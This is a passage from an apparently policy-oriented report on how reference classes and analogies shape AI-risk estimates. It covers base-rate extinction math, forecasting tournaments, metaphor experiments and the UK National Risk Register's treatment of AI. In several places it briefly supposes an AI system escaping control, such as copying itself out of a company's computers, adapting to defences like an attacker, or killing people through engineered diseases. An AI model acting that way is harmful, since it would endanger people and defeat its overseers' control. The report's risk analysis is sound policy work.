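No invention has caused human extinction, so the simple frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method to get a more credible number.

Let *p* be the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, and suppose that *k* out of *n* past inventions did so. The forecaster begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of *p* is before looking at any cases. Freitas-Groff uses one named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which the plausibility of *p* is proportional to

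*p*<sup>−½</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>−½</sup>.

If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing *k* extinctions among *n* inventions is proportional to

*p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

Multiplying the two gives the plausibility of *p* after looking at the record:

*p*<sup>*k*−½</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*−½</sup>.

This is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which is

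(*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

With no extinctions among *n* past inventions, *k* is zero and the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary invention to the record and counts it as half an extinction.

The answer then depends on *n*, the number of threatening inventions, which Freitas-Groff counts in three ways. The case counts in this table are calculated from Freitas-Groff's percentages.

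| Method of counting | Cases | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest rate that the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention singly | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| An estimate of how many past technologies would have seemed threatening, using the share of today's emerging ones that do | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

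Grouping the same inventions into broad categories multiplies the estimate by eight. For the last column, Freitas-Groff finds the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* harmless inventions, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 1%. A short record can rule out very little. With nine categories, even a 40% chance of extinction from each would leave a 1% chance of surviving them all.

Surprisingly, the formula also gives a higher estimate for AI to someone who takes fewer past fears seriously. Someone who agrees with Andreessen that people panic about every new technology might list a thousand false alarms, which would bring the estimate down to 0.05%. Someone who thinks that only three earlier inventions posed a credible threat would get 12.5%. An official who thinks most past fears were silly must therefore either leave them out, which raises the estimate for AI, or include them, which treats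 the fear of AI as equally silly when that is the point in dispute.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the forecaster instead treats every value of *p* as equally plausible at the start, the estimate becomes 1/(*n* + 2), which is 9% for nine categories instead of 5%. With no cases at all, both methods give 50%. Freitas-Groff regards these figures as something like an upper bound because they leave out everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

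Past cases can also make the risk look too low. If an invention had caused extinction, nobody would be left to count it, so every living forecaster will find that *k* is zero however dangerous inventions are. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats such as asteroids and thinks it matters less for recent, man-made ones. Even so, a record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than a record of safe flights, because a plane crash leaves other people alive to record it.

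### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can also give a personal judgement that combines past cases with everything else they know about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament in which it asked 169 people for such judgements about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Of the participants, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Everyone worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

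Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes extinction, among those who answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
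| The same people, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Some of the sceptics' arguments relied on past cases, such as the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI. Others concerned details, such as the claim that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing people in remote places. More worried people answered that a system might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of, and that it might need to succeed only once.

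The last row of the table shows that the two groups disagreed about more than when AGI would arrive. When told to assume it arrived by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate more than fourfold, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the sceptics' forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 0.12% and the worried group's as 20%. The institute picked these participants because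 they disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who were good at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and their advantage came from predicting each other's answers.

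The numbers may also depend on how the institute asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) asked whether the experts' figures had the same problem. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for people used to probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. The commenters also questioned the mix of participants, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

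### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

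Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the short-range questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. The people who forecast best in the short run did not hold any particular view about long-run risk. The AI results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. A person can be wrong about the pace of AI progress and still be right that a very capable system would not kill everyone.

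The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June, which asked about a catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause one by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI instead matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the experts gave a 62% chance by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. That forecast is more useful to a regulator, because an event of that size could happen soon enough to show whether the forecasters were right.

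The panel also forecast which past technologies AI would resemble in its overall effect on society by 2040. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be on a level with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who considered electricity's level the most likely rose from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% the following spring. Superforecasters, who had earlier favoured the level of credit cards, moved further in the same direction. The panel rated the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so its answers don't give a probability of catastrophe. But its members did divide their confidence among several classes, as Manheim recommends, and changed the shares as AI improved.

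### When past cases have beaten unaided judgement

Officials mostly reason from one remembered case. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more systematic way to reason from past cases. They asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

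In Green and Armstrong's procedure for forecasting conflicts, each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't discard an inconvenient case at the end. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make experts' forecasts more accurate.

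The 60% may partly reflect who those experts were, since people with direct experience of similar conflicts might have forecast better by any method. A later study of the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015), structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 5.1% over unaided judgement.

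Simple rules did well in the 2022 tournament too. On the questions the institute could check, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change is accurate while nothing changes, but it would have missed every past catastrophe.

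Past cases have helped most where forecasters had many similar ones, as with railway costs, or where a trend continued. They have also helped forecast people's decisions in conflicts, where there were fewer cases but the forecasters knew some of them first-hand. Human extinction caused by AI meets none of these conditions. No expert has direct experience of anything close to it, and the most similar cases are extinctions like that of the mammoths.

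Some other questions officials face about AI meet the conditions better. One is whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres. That would be a decision in a conflict, the kind Green and Armstrong studied, and some diplomats have negotiated arms inspections themselves. Each of these diplomats could list several past negotiations, including failed ones, and rate how similar they were to this case before seeing what forecast the comparison produced.

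## Whether analogies change what officials and the public believe

A comparison can change what people think of AI even when it is poor evidence about AI. Khong argued that analogies shaped the American decisions on Vietnam, whereas Taylor and Rourke found that members of Congress in 1991 followed party and ideology and used analogies to justify their choice. Researchers can't rerun those decisions without the analogies, but they can give randomly chosen groups the same information, change only the comparison, and see whether the groups reach different conclusions.

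If analogies shape judgement, people who read that AI resembles nuclear weapons should end up more worried than people who read that it resembles electricity, whichever party they support. If analogies are only rhetoric and people's views already follow from their interests and loyalties, the two groups should hardly differ, or only people who already liked the conclusion should change their views.

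Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) conclude in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* that, on balance, the experiments political scientists had run by 2024 suggested that analogies have weak effects or none. In Chile, for example, a comparison between police brutality and repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

### What made state legislators click

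In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested messages about AI on US state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices in late 2021 and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank. The competition story described growing competition between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

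The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet and by webinar registration and attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if a hypothetical 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story.

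Legislators in both parties were as likely to look at messages about the ethics of AI as at messages about competition. An official who reads about competition with China is likely to think of AI as a strategic technology, while one who reads about a wrongful arrest may think of it as a defective product.

However, clicks show only attention. Schiff and Schiff did not measure what legislators believed afterwards or how they voted, and a legislator may open a story about China to disagree with it. The stories also described real events rather than drawing analogies between AI and an older technology.

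Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a study in which researchers emailed legislators about substance use. Including a story about the sender's own experience or motives led to more clicks on a fact sheet, but a story about someone else led to fewer opens and clicks. A test of analogies on officials would therefore need to keep the sender and the style of the message the same.

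### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a comparison can change policy views is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) asked people to read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and then say what the city should do. One version of the report called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, with the same crime statistics in both. The researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

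| What the researchers changed | People recruited | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrases in the report | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 347 | 71% | 54% |
| A word in a separate task before the report | 312 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, with readers choosing what to investigate | 185 | 40% | 22% |
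| One word in the last sentence, with readers choosing what to investigate | 190 | 31% | 36% |

Merely thinking about beasts or viruses beforehand had no effect, and neither did a metaphor at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer from this that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what follows. For example, a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems" means something different to a reader thinking of an animal attack than to one thinking of an infection.

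In the first experiment, only 3% of readers said the metaphor influenced their answer. Most pointed to the statistics, which both groups had seen. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that the metaphor still had an effect when readers chose from a list of policies and could compare the options.

In two of the 2011 experiments, the metaphor shifted support for enforcement by around 20 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8. This suggests that party loyalty doesn't decide everything, but the metaphor had less effect on Republicans. Their answers fitted the metaphor they had read 49% of the time, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for Democrats and independents.

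Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) later failed to find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, which reports one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and removed the other figurative language from half the reports. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's views both before and after reading. Reading about rising crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

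Three of these experiments were too small to detect a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth with 1,026 people in the final sample. Of those who read "beast", 53% ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five listed policies differently. Both teams had counted this policy, developing neighbourhood watch programmes, as enforcement. In the earlier research, 35 people rated it 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it 37 on average. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighbourhood watch as reform, the effect reappeared in the data from the fourth experiment.

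Recoding someone else's data after seeing the result is weak evidence, because a researcher who tries enough codings may find one that gives the desired result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky provided better evidence with a new experiment in which 521 people chose only between police patrols and education programmes. The metaphor again affected their choices. In 2016, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found the effect, with no difference between metaphor and simile.

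The effect is probably real, but it disappears when one answer on a list changes its meaning or when the metaphor moves to the end of a paragraph. An effect that fragile is unlikely to determine national policy by itself. If it does carry over to AI, it would most likely appear when the comparison comes at the start of an official document. An official who opens a briefing under the heading "weapons technologies" sees the comparison before any of the facts, and the crime metaphor worked when it came first.

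### Historical analogies in arguments for military action

Blair and colleagues tested analogies of the kind Khong studied. In three experiments, 4,444 Americans read descriptions of imaginary crises set in 2030. In each crisis a president chose a policy, and some participants also read the president's analogy for it. Participants rated whether the president had chosen the best strategy.

| Crisis | President's decision | Analogy | Did it raise approval of the strategy? |
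|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | A strong military response | Munich | Yes |
| China builds a military base in Panama | A naval blockade | The Cuban Missile Crisis | Yes |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar | Military intervention | The Bosnian War | Yes |
| Iran's nuclear programme | A limited strike instead of regime change | The Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War | No clear effect |

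On average, an analogy added 7.4 percentage points to the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. Blair and colleagues suggest that the comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippines failed because they were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government rather than for the strike the president had ordered. If so, comparing AI with nuclear weapons would help a proposal that nuclear history directly supports, such as inspections, more than one that the comparison only makes sound urgent.

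Analogies improved opinions of the president more than opinions of the policy. The share of people who saw qualities such as competence and knowledge of history in the president rose by 14.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for the share who expected the policy to succeed and 5.8 points for the share who thought its benefits exceeded its costs. Analogies may appeal to people partly because they make the speaker sound well informed.

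These effects generally appeared among Democrats and Republicans, and among both hawks and doves. That contradicts the idea that analogies persuade only people who already agree. The exception was the Bosnian comparison, which worked less well on Republicans.

But in the first two experiments, the president in the control group gave no reason, so the analogy might have worked only because people prefer a president who offers an explanation. Blair and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, which again used the invasion of Taiwan. Some participants read that the president was relying on gut instinct, and others that the president was following the advice of government experts. In each case, the president concluded that China was expansionist and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests. The Munich analogy was more persuasive than gut instinct, but not detectably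 more or less persuasive than expert advice.

An official who can give a good reason may therefore gain little by adding a historical comparison. The participants were ordinary citizens judging someone else's decision, so the experiments can't show whether analogies help leaders make up their own minds, as Khong claimed. Blair and colleagues expect similar results among political elites, citing research that experiments on the public tend to replicate with elites, but they did not test this.

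### Risk, benefit and the metaphors people choose for AI

Opinions about AI can change quickly. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study became more worried about an AI catastrophe after reading a few headlines about one. But those headlines described the danger directly, so the study doesn't show that people would react the same way to a description of an ordinary AI system that merely compared it to a nuclear weapon.

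If a comparison made AI seem more dangerous, it might also increase support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, while left–right ideology made no difference. But the survey didn't change anyone's sense of the risk, so it can't show that doing so would change their views on regulation. It included an experiment, but participants compared designs for AI rules, not descriptions of AI.

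*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) comes closer to examining which category people use. It used a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, to examine whether people see military AI as an extension of the AI they know from chatbots and image generators, or let fears about "killer robots" colour their view of all military AI. People who saw AI in general as more beneficial were also more supportive of military AI. At least some of the public therefore seem to judge military AI partly by the AI they already know. However, the survey didn't assign anyone to either way of thinking, and a general liking for technology could explain both opinions.

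In *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 12,000 Americans made their own comparisons by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers grouped the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a friend, a library, a god and a thief. Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, on measures the researchers calculated with language models.

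People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Together, the metaphors and the qualities they implied accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. But an artist who believes that AI companies stole her work may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Cheng and colleagues did not assign metaphors to participants, so their results can't show whether the metaphors affected trust or only reflected it.

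### War language and national champions

Advocates of tighter control of AI often describe it in the language of war, as a threat to democracy or a battle over privacy. Stone (2024) warned in *International AI Narratives Research* that this could backfire. Stone studied about 300,000 words on AI by politicians, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and members of the public in the EU, the UK and the United States. People from industry consistently talked about a race, while campaigners used many metaphors, often including war.

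Stone argues that a war needs an enemy, and campaigners don't agree on one. Most people distrust large technology companies but don't consider them evil enough to go to war against. So they settle on a foreign state, usually China, as a more plausible enemy, and then want their own country's companies to win. A campaigner trying to restrain an AI company could therefore increase support for treating it as a national champion.

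This is an interpretation of what people said. Stone did not measure whether hearing war language made anyone more supportive of a national champion. People who already fear China may be more likely both to talk about war and to support their own country's companies. Stone relies partly on the crime experiment but doesn't mention the failed replications. Stone also describes the experiment's texts as full of vivid language, although at most two phrases differed between them.

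Researchers could test the claim directly by describing AI to different groups as a war without a named enemy, as a war against careless companies, or in neutral terms, and then asking whether the government should support its largest AI company. If Stone is right, support should be highest among people who read about a war with no named enemy.

*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) catalogues 49 common ways of framing an issue, which would help with such studies. Stone built the catalogue from 685 metaphors in an existing database and 82 earlier studies, so that different researchers could label a speech in the same way. Researchers can use it to find out who talks about an AI race and how often, but it doesn't measure the effect on listeners.

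People who try to influence policy evidently think such language works. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how they strategically promote economic, geopolitical and ethical ways of defining AI to American policymakers. Companies and campaigners could be wrong that the language works, or they could be using it mainly to rally existing supporters.

### What local officials believed before and after ChatGPT

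For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had appeared. The results are now dated and don't cover state or national politicians, but they show how quickly officials' views can change.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
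|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| The overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about what AI would do, such as increase surveillance and misinformation, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. An analogy that changed only how dangerous officials think AI is might therefore leave their partisan disagreement about regulation unchanged.

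However, support for regulation among Republicans rose by 25 percentage points in a year, far more than the effect of any analogy in the foreign policy experiments. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out others. The survey measured the effects officials expected and the policies they wanted, so it doesn't show whether they had begun to compare AI with different technologies.

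Across both surveys, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles are most relevant to those questions. People without a firm view may be easier to influence, but they may also know too little about the earlier technology for the comparison to mean much to them.

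### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned national policymakers to different reference classes for AI and measured what they believed afterwards. Schiff and Schiff experimented on politicians but measured clicks rather than beliefs. Blair and colleagues varied the analogy and measured opinions, but they studied the public, and their topic was foreign policy. Hatz calls the analogy between AI and nuclear technology particularly prevalent and influential. Counting speeches and articles can show that the analogy is prevalent, but not that it influences officials' beliefs.

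Politicians will take part in such research. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare their positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others.

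A similar experiment on AI could give every participant the same two-page briefing about one AI system, from the same sender, with only the opening paragraph changed. For four groups, that paragraph would compare the system to electricity and the internet, to nuclear weapons and pandemics, to hypersonic missiles and advanced chips, or to aircraft and medicines. A fifth group would read no comparison. The comparison should come first because the crime metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of a text.

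The researchers would also need to separate the effect of each analogy from that of the argument it carries. Some participants could read that AI will take decades to change the economy because firms have to reorganise their work, with no mention of electricity. If they reached the same conclusions as people who read about electric motors, the historical comparison would have added nothing to the argument. The third experiment by Blair and colleagues suggests that this could well happen.

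After the briefing, participants would estimate the chance of several harms and say when they expected the largest effects. They would also divide an imaginary £100 million between helping businesses adopt AI, monitoring large training runs abroad, staying ahead of rival countries and testing products before release. Each option fits one of the four groupings, so the researchers could state in advance which option should get more money under each comparison. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

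The main obstacle is the number of national policymakers. Suppose that about half of each group would support some policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*<sup>2</sup>.

Detecting the 7.4-point effect that Blair and colleagues found (*d* = 0.074) would require about 720 people per group, or about 3,600 for five groups. The US Congress has only 535 voting members, and the House of Commons has 650. An 18-point effect, like the one in the first crime experiment, would require about 120 people per group.

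Researchers could recruit enough participants by including legislators' staff and civil servants, who write many of the briefings. They could also ask for participants' views a few weeks beforehand. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones would cut the required sample by nearly two-thirds. The delay would make participants less likely to remember their first answers and repeat them.

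Knowing participants' party and earlier views would also help to decide between the two positions. If the comparison with nuclear weapons raised the estimated chance of catastrophe among officials of every party, including initial sceptics, that would be good evidence that the choice of reference class shapes judgement. If only officials who were already worried raised their estimates, the analogy would look more like a way of rallying supporters.

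A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. Officials who have heard AI compared to nuclear weapons for years may already have been influenced by the comparison, and reading one more paragraph about it would then change little. Researchers could check for this by running the same experiment on a technology that officials have barely discussed.

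## Whether official categories change attention and spending

A change in an official's view of AI affects a budget only if someone also takes charge of the risk, writes a plan for it and asks for money. Governments often assign those jobs by category. The UK is a good place to look for effects of these categories because it publishes scored lists of national risks and has revised them several times since ChatGPT appeared.

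### How the UK scores an emergency

The main list is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. It covers acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) describes 89 of them, including wildfires, rail accidents and attacks on NATO allies.

The government department responsible for each risk first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that its officials still consider plausible after discarding the highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for attacks. They can use records and models to estimate the chance of a flood, while for an attack they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the target's weaknesses.

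Officials also judge how much harm the scenario would do in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. They combine the results into one impact score. Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the scores.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
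| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Scores for likelihood and impact place each risk on a five-by-five matrix. In the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

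The top band for deaths starts just above 1,000, so an accident that killed 2,000 people and a war that killed two million would both score 5. If AI were on the matrix, a reader could not tell from its position whether officials feared a bad industrial accident or the end of civilisation. Officials might also exclude human extinction as too unlikely when writing the scenario.

### What a place on the register leads to

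*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that each risk has a lead department, which must make sure there are arrangements for planning, response and recovery. The COBR Directorate, which runs the government's crisis response, picks risks to prioritise, develops contingency plans and coordinates the departments. The government also rehearses some emergencies, and recently held its largest ever pandemic exercise. It has also opened a resilience academy that can train up to 4,000 people a year.

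Local bodies have legal duties too. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* cites the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires "Category 1 responders", such as councils and the emergency services, to assess the risk of emergencies they would have to respond to. The national register helps them decide what to assess, but the Act's duty covers emergencies whether or not ministers have listed them.

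Listing a risk on the National Risk Register does not bring a budget or guarantee a good plan, as Britain's preparations for the wrong pandemic showed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that the pandemic scenario still looked too mild after COVID-19. The scenario's death rate of 2.5% among people with symptoms came from a 2011 flu strategy.

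### Why AI is on a different list

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 long-term risks and gives none of them a likelihood or impact score. The government argues that these risks are too systemic and enduring for probabilistic assessment to work well. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks make others worse.

Chronic risks can do severe harm. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) put deaths from antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive drugs, at 7,600 a year in the UK. It put the cost of serious and organised crime at at least £37 billion a year. Either figure would fall in the top band of the impact scale if it came from a single event. Chronic risks are distinguished by the response they need. Emergency crews can rescue people from a flooded town, but drug resistance calls for lasting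 changes in how doctors and farmers use antibiotics.

The AI entry concentrates on the most capable models. Besides disinformation, crime and lost jobs, it covers biased decisions, sabotage of training data, privacy, copyright, images of child sexual abuse, inequality between countries and energy use. It says that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but does not mention loss of control. The government also advises organisations that run their own workshops to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". This advice is sensible for a company planning its staffing, but it could discourage people from thinking through the worst cases.

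A diagram in the entry links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, because someone might use a frontier model to design a biological weapon. The attack is acute because it happens at a particular time and needs police, hospitals and decontamination teams. The model is a lasting condition that makes attacks more likely, as a warmer climate makes floods more likely. This distinction is consistent, but it puts some of AI's worst effects on the scored list under other names. Someone who looks up the score for a biological attack can't see how much AI contributed to that score.

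Loss of control is harder to classify as chronic or acute. It would be a chronic risk if people gradually handed over decisions until they could no longer take them back. It could also begin suddenly, if a system copied itself out of a company's computers. An escape would need an emergency response, as acute risks do, but the government's guide also describes acute risks as time-bound, and an escape might have no clear end.

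The scoring method would also need some adjustment. Officials assess accidents over five years and attacks over two, because attackers can change their methods quickly. If an AI system pursued a goal its makers had not intended, they would see that as an accident, but the system might adapt to defences like an attacker.

### AI in the registers from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Source | How AI appears |
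|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | National Risk Register | One of four examples of chronic risks, without a score |
| January 2025 | National Risk Register | In a list of chronic risks, with the analysis still classified |
| July 2025 | *Chronic Risks Analysis* | A full public entry, without a score |
| February 2026 | Answer to Parliament | Chronic, with loss of control in a separate departmental register |
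| July 2026 | National Risk Register and guide | Still chronic, and a factor that can worsen acute risks |

The 2023 and 2025 registers both acknowledged that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their two examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy.

In February 2026 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Jarvis did not say yes or no, but replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which covered the full spectrum of AI risks, including loss of control. The government therefore recognises the risk, but Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for it, so readers can't use his answer to compare it with a flood or a pandemic.

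The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reports that it added seven risks. According to the guide, these are:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a digital failure like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
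- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Several of these involve technology, but none is an AI system acting outside human control. The guide lists AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and says it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. Whenever departments update an acute risk, they must show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse.

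This requirement could bring AI into the scores indirectly, but the likelihood bands are so wide that a large change can leave a score unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the likelihood of the new attack on data infrastructure as 5% to 25%, so the score would stay the same if AI raised the chance from 6% to 24%.

### Whether AI should have an acute entry

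The government's best argument for the chronic label is that emergency planners prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so they don't need an entry for every cause. A hospital needs the same backup generators whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system has cut off its electricity. AI also affects so many things that a single scenario would leave most of them out. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government was taking a "long-term, science-led approach" that allowed for the possibility of very rapid progress.

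The choice of scenario would also largely determine the score. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If that risk were the same in each of the 78 years, the chance in any five of them would be

1 − 0.88<sup>5/78</sup> ≈ 0.8%,

which is a likelihood score of 2. The superforecasters' 2.13% works out at about 0.14%, a score of 1. The impact score would presumably be 5 either way.

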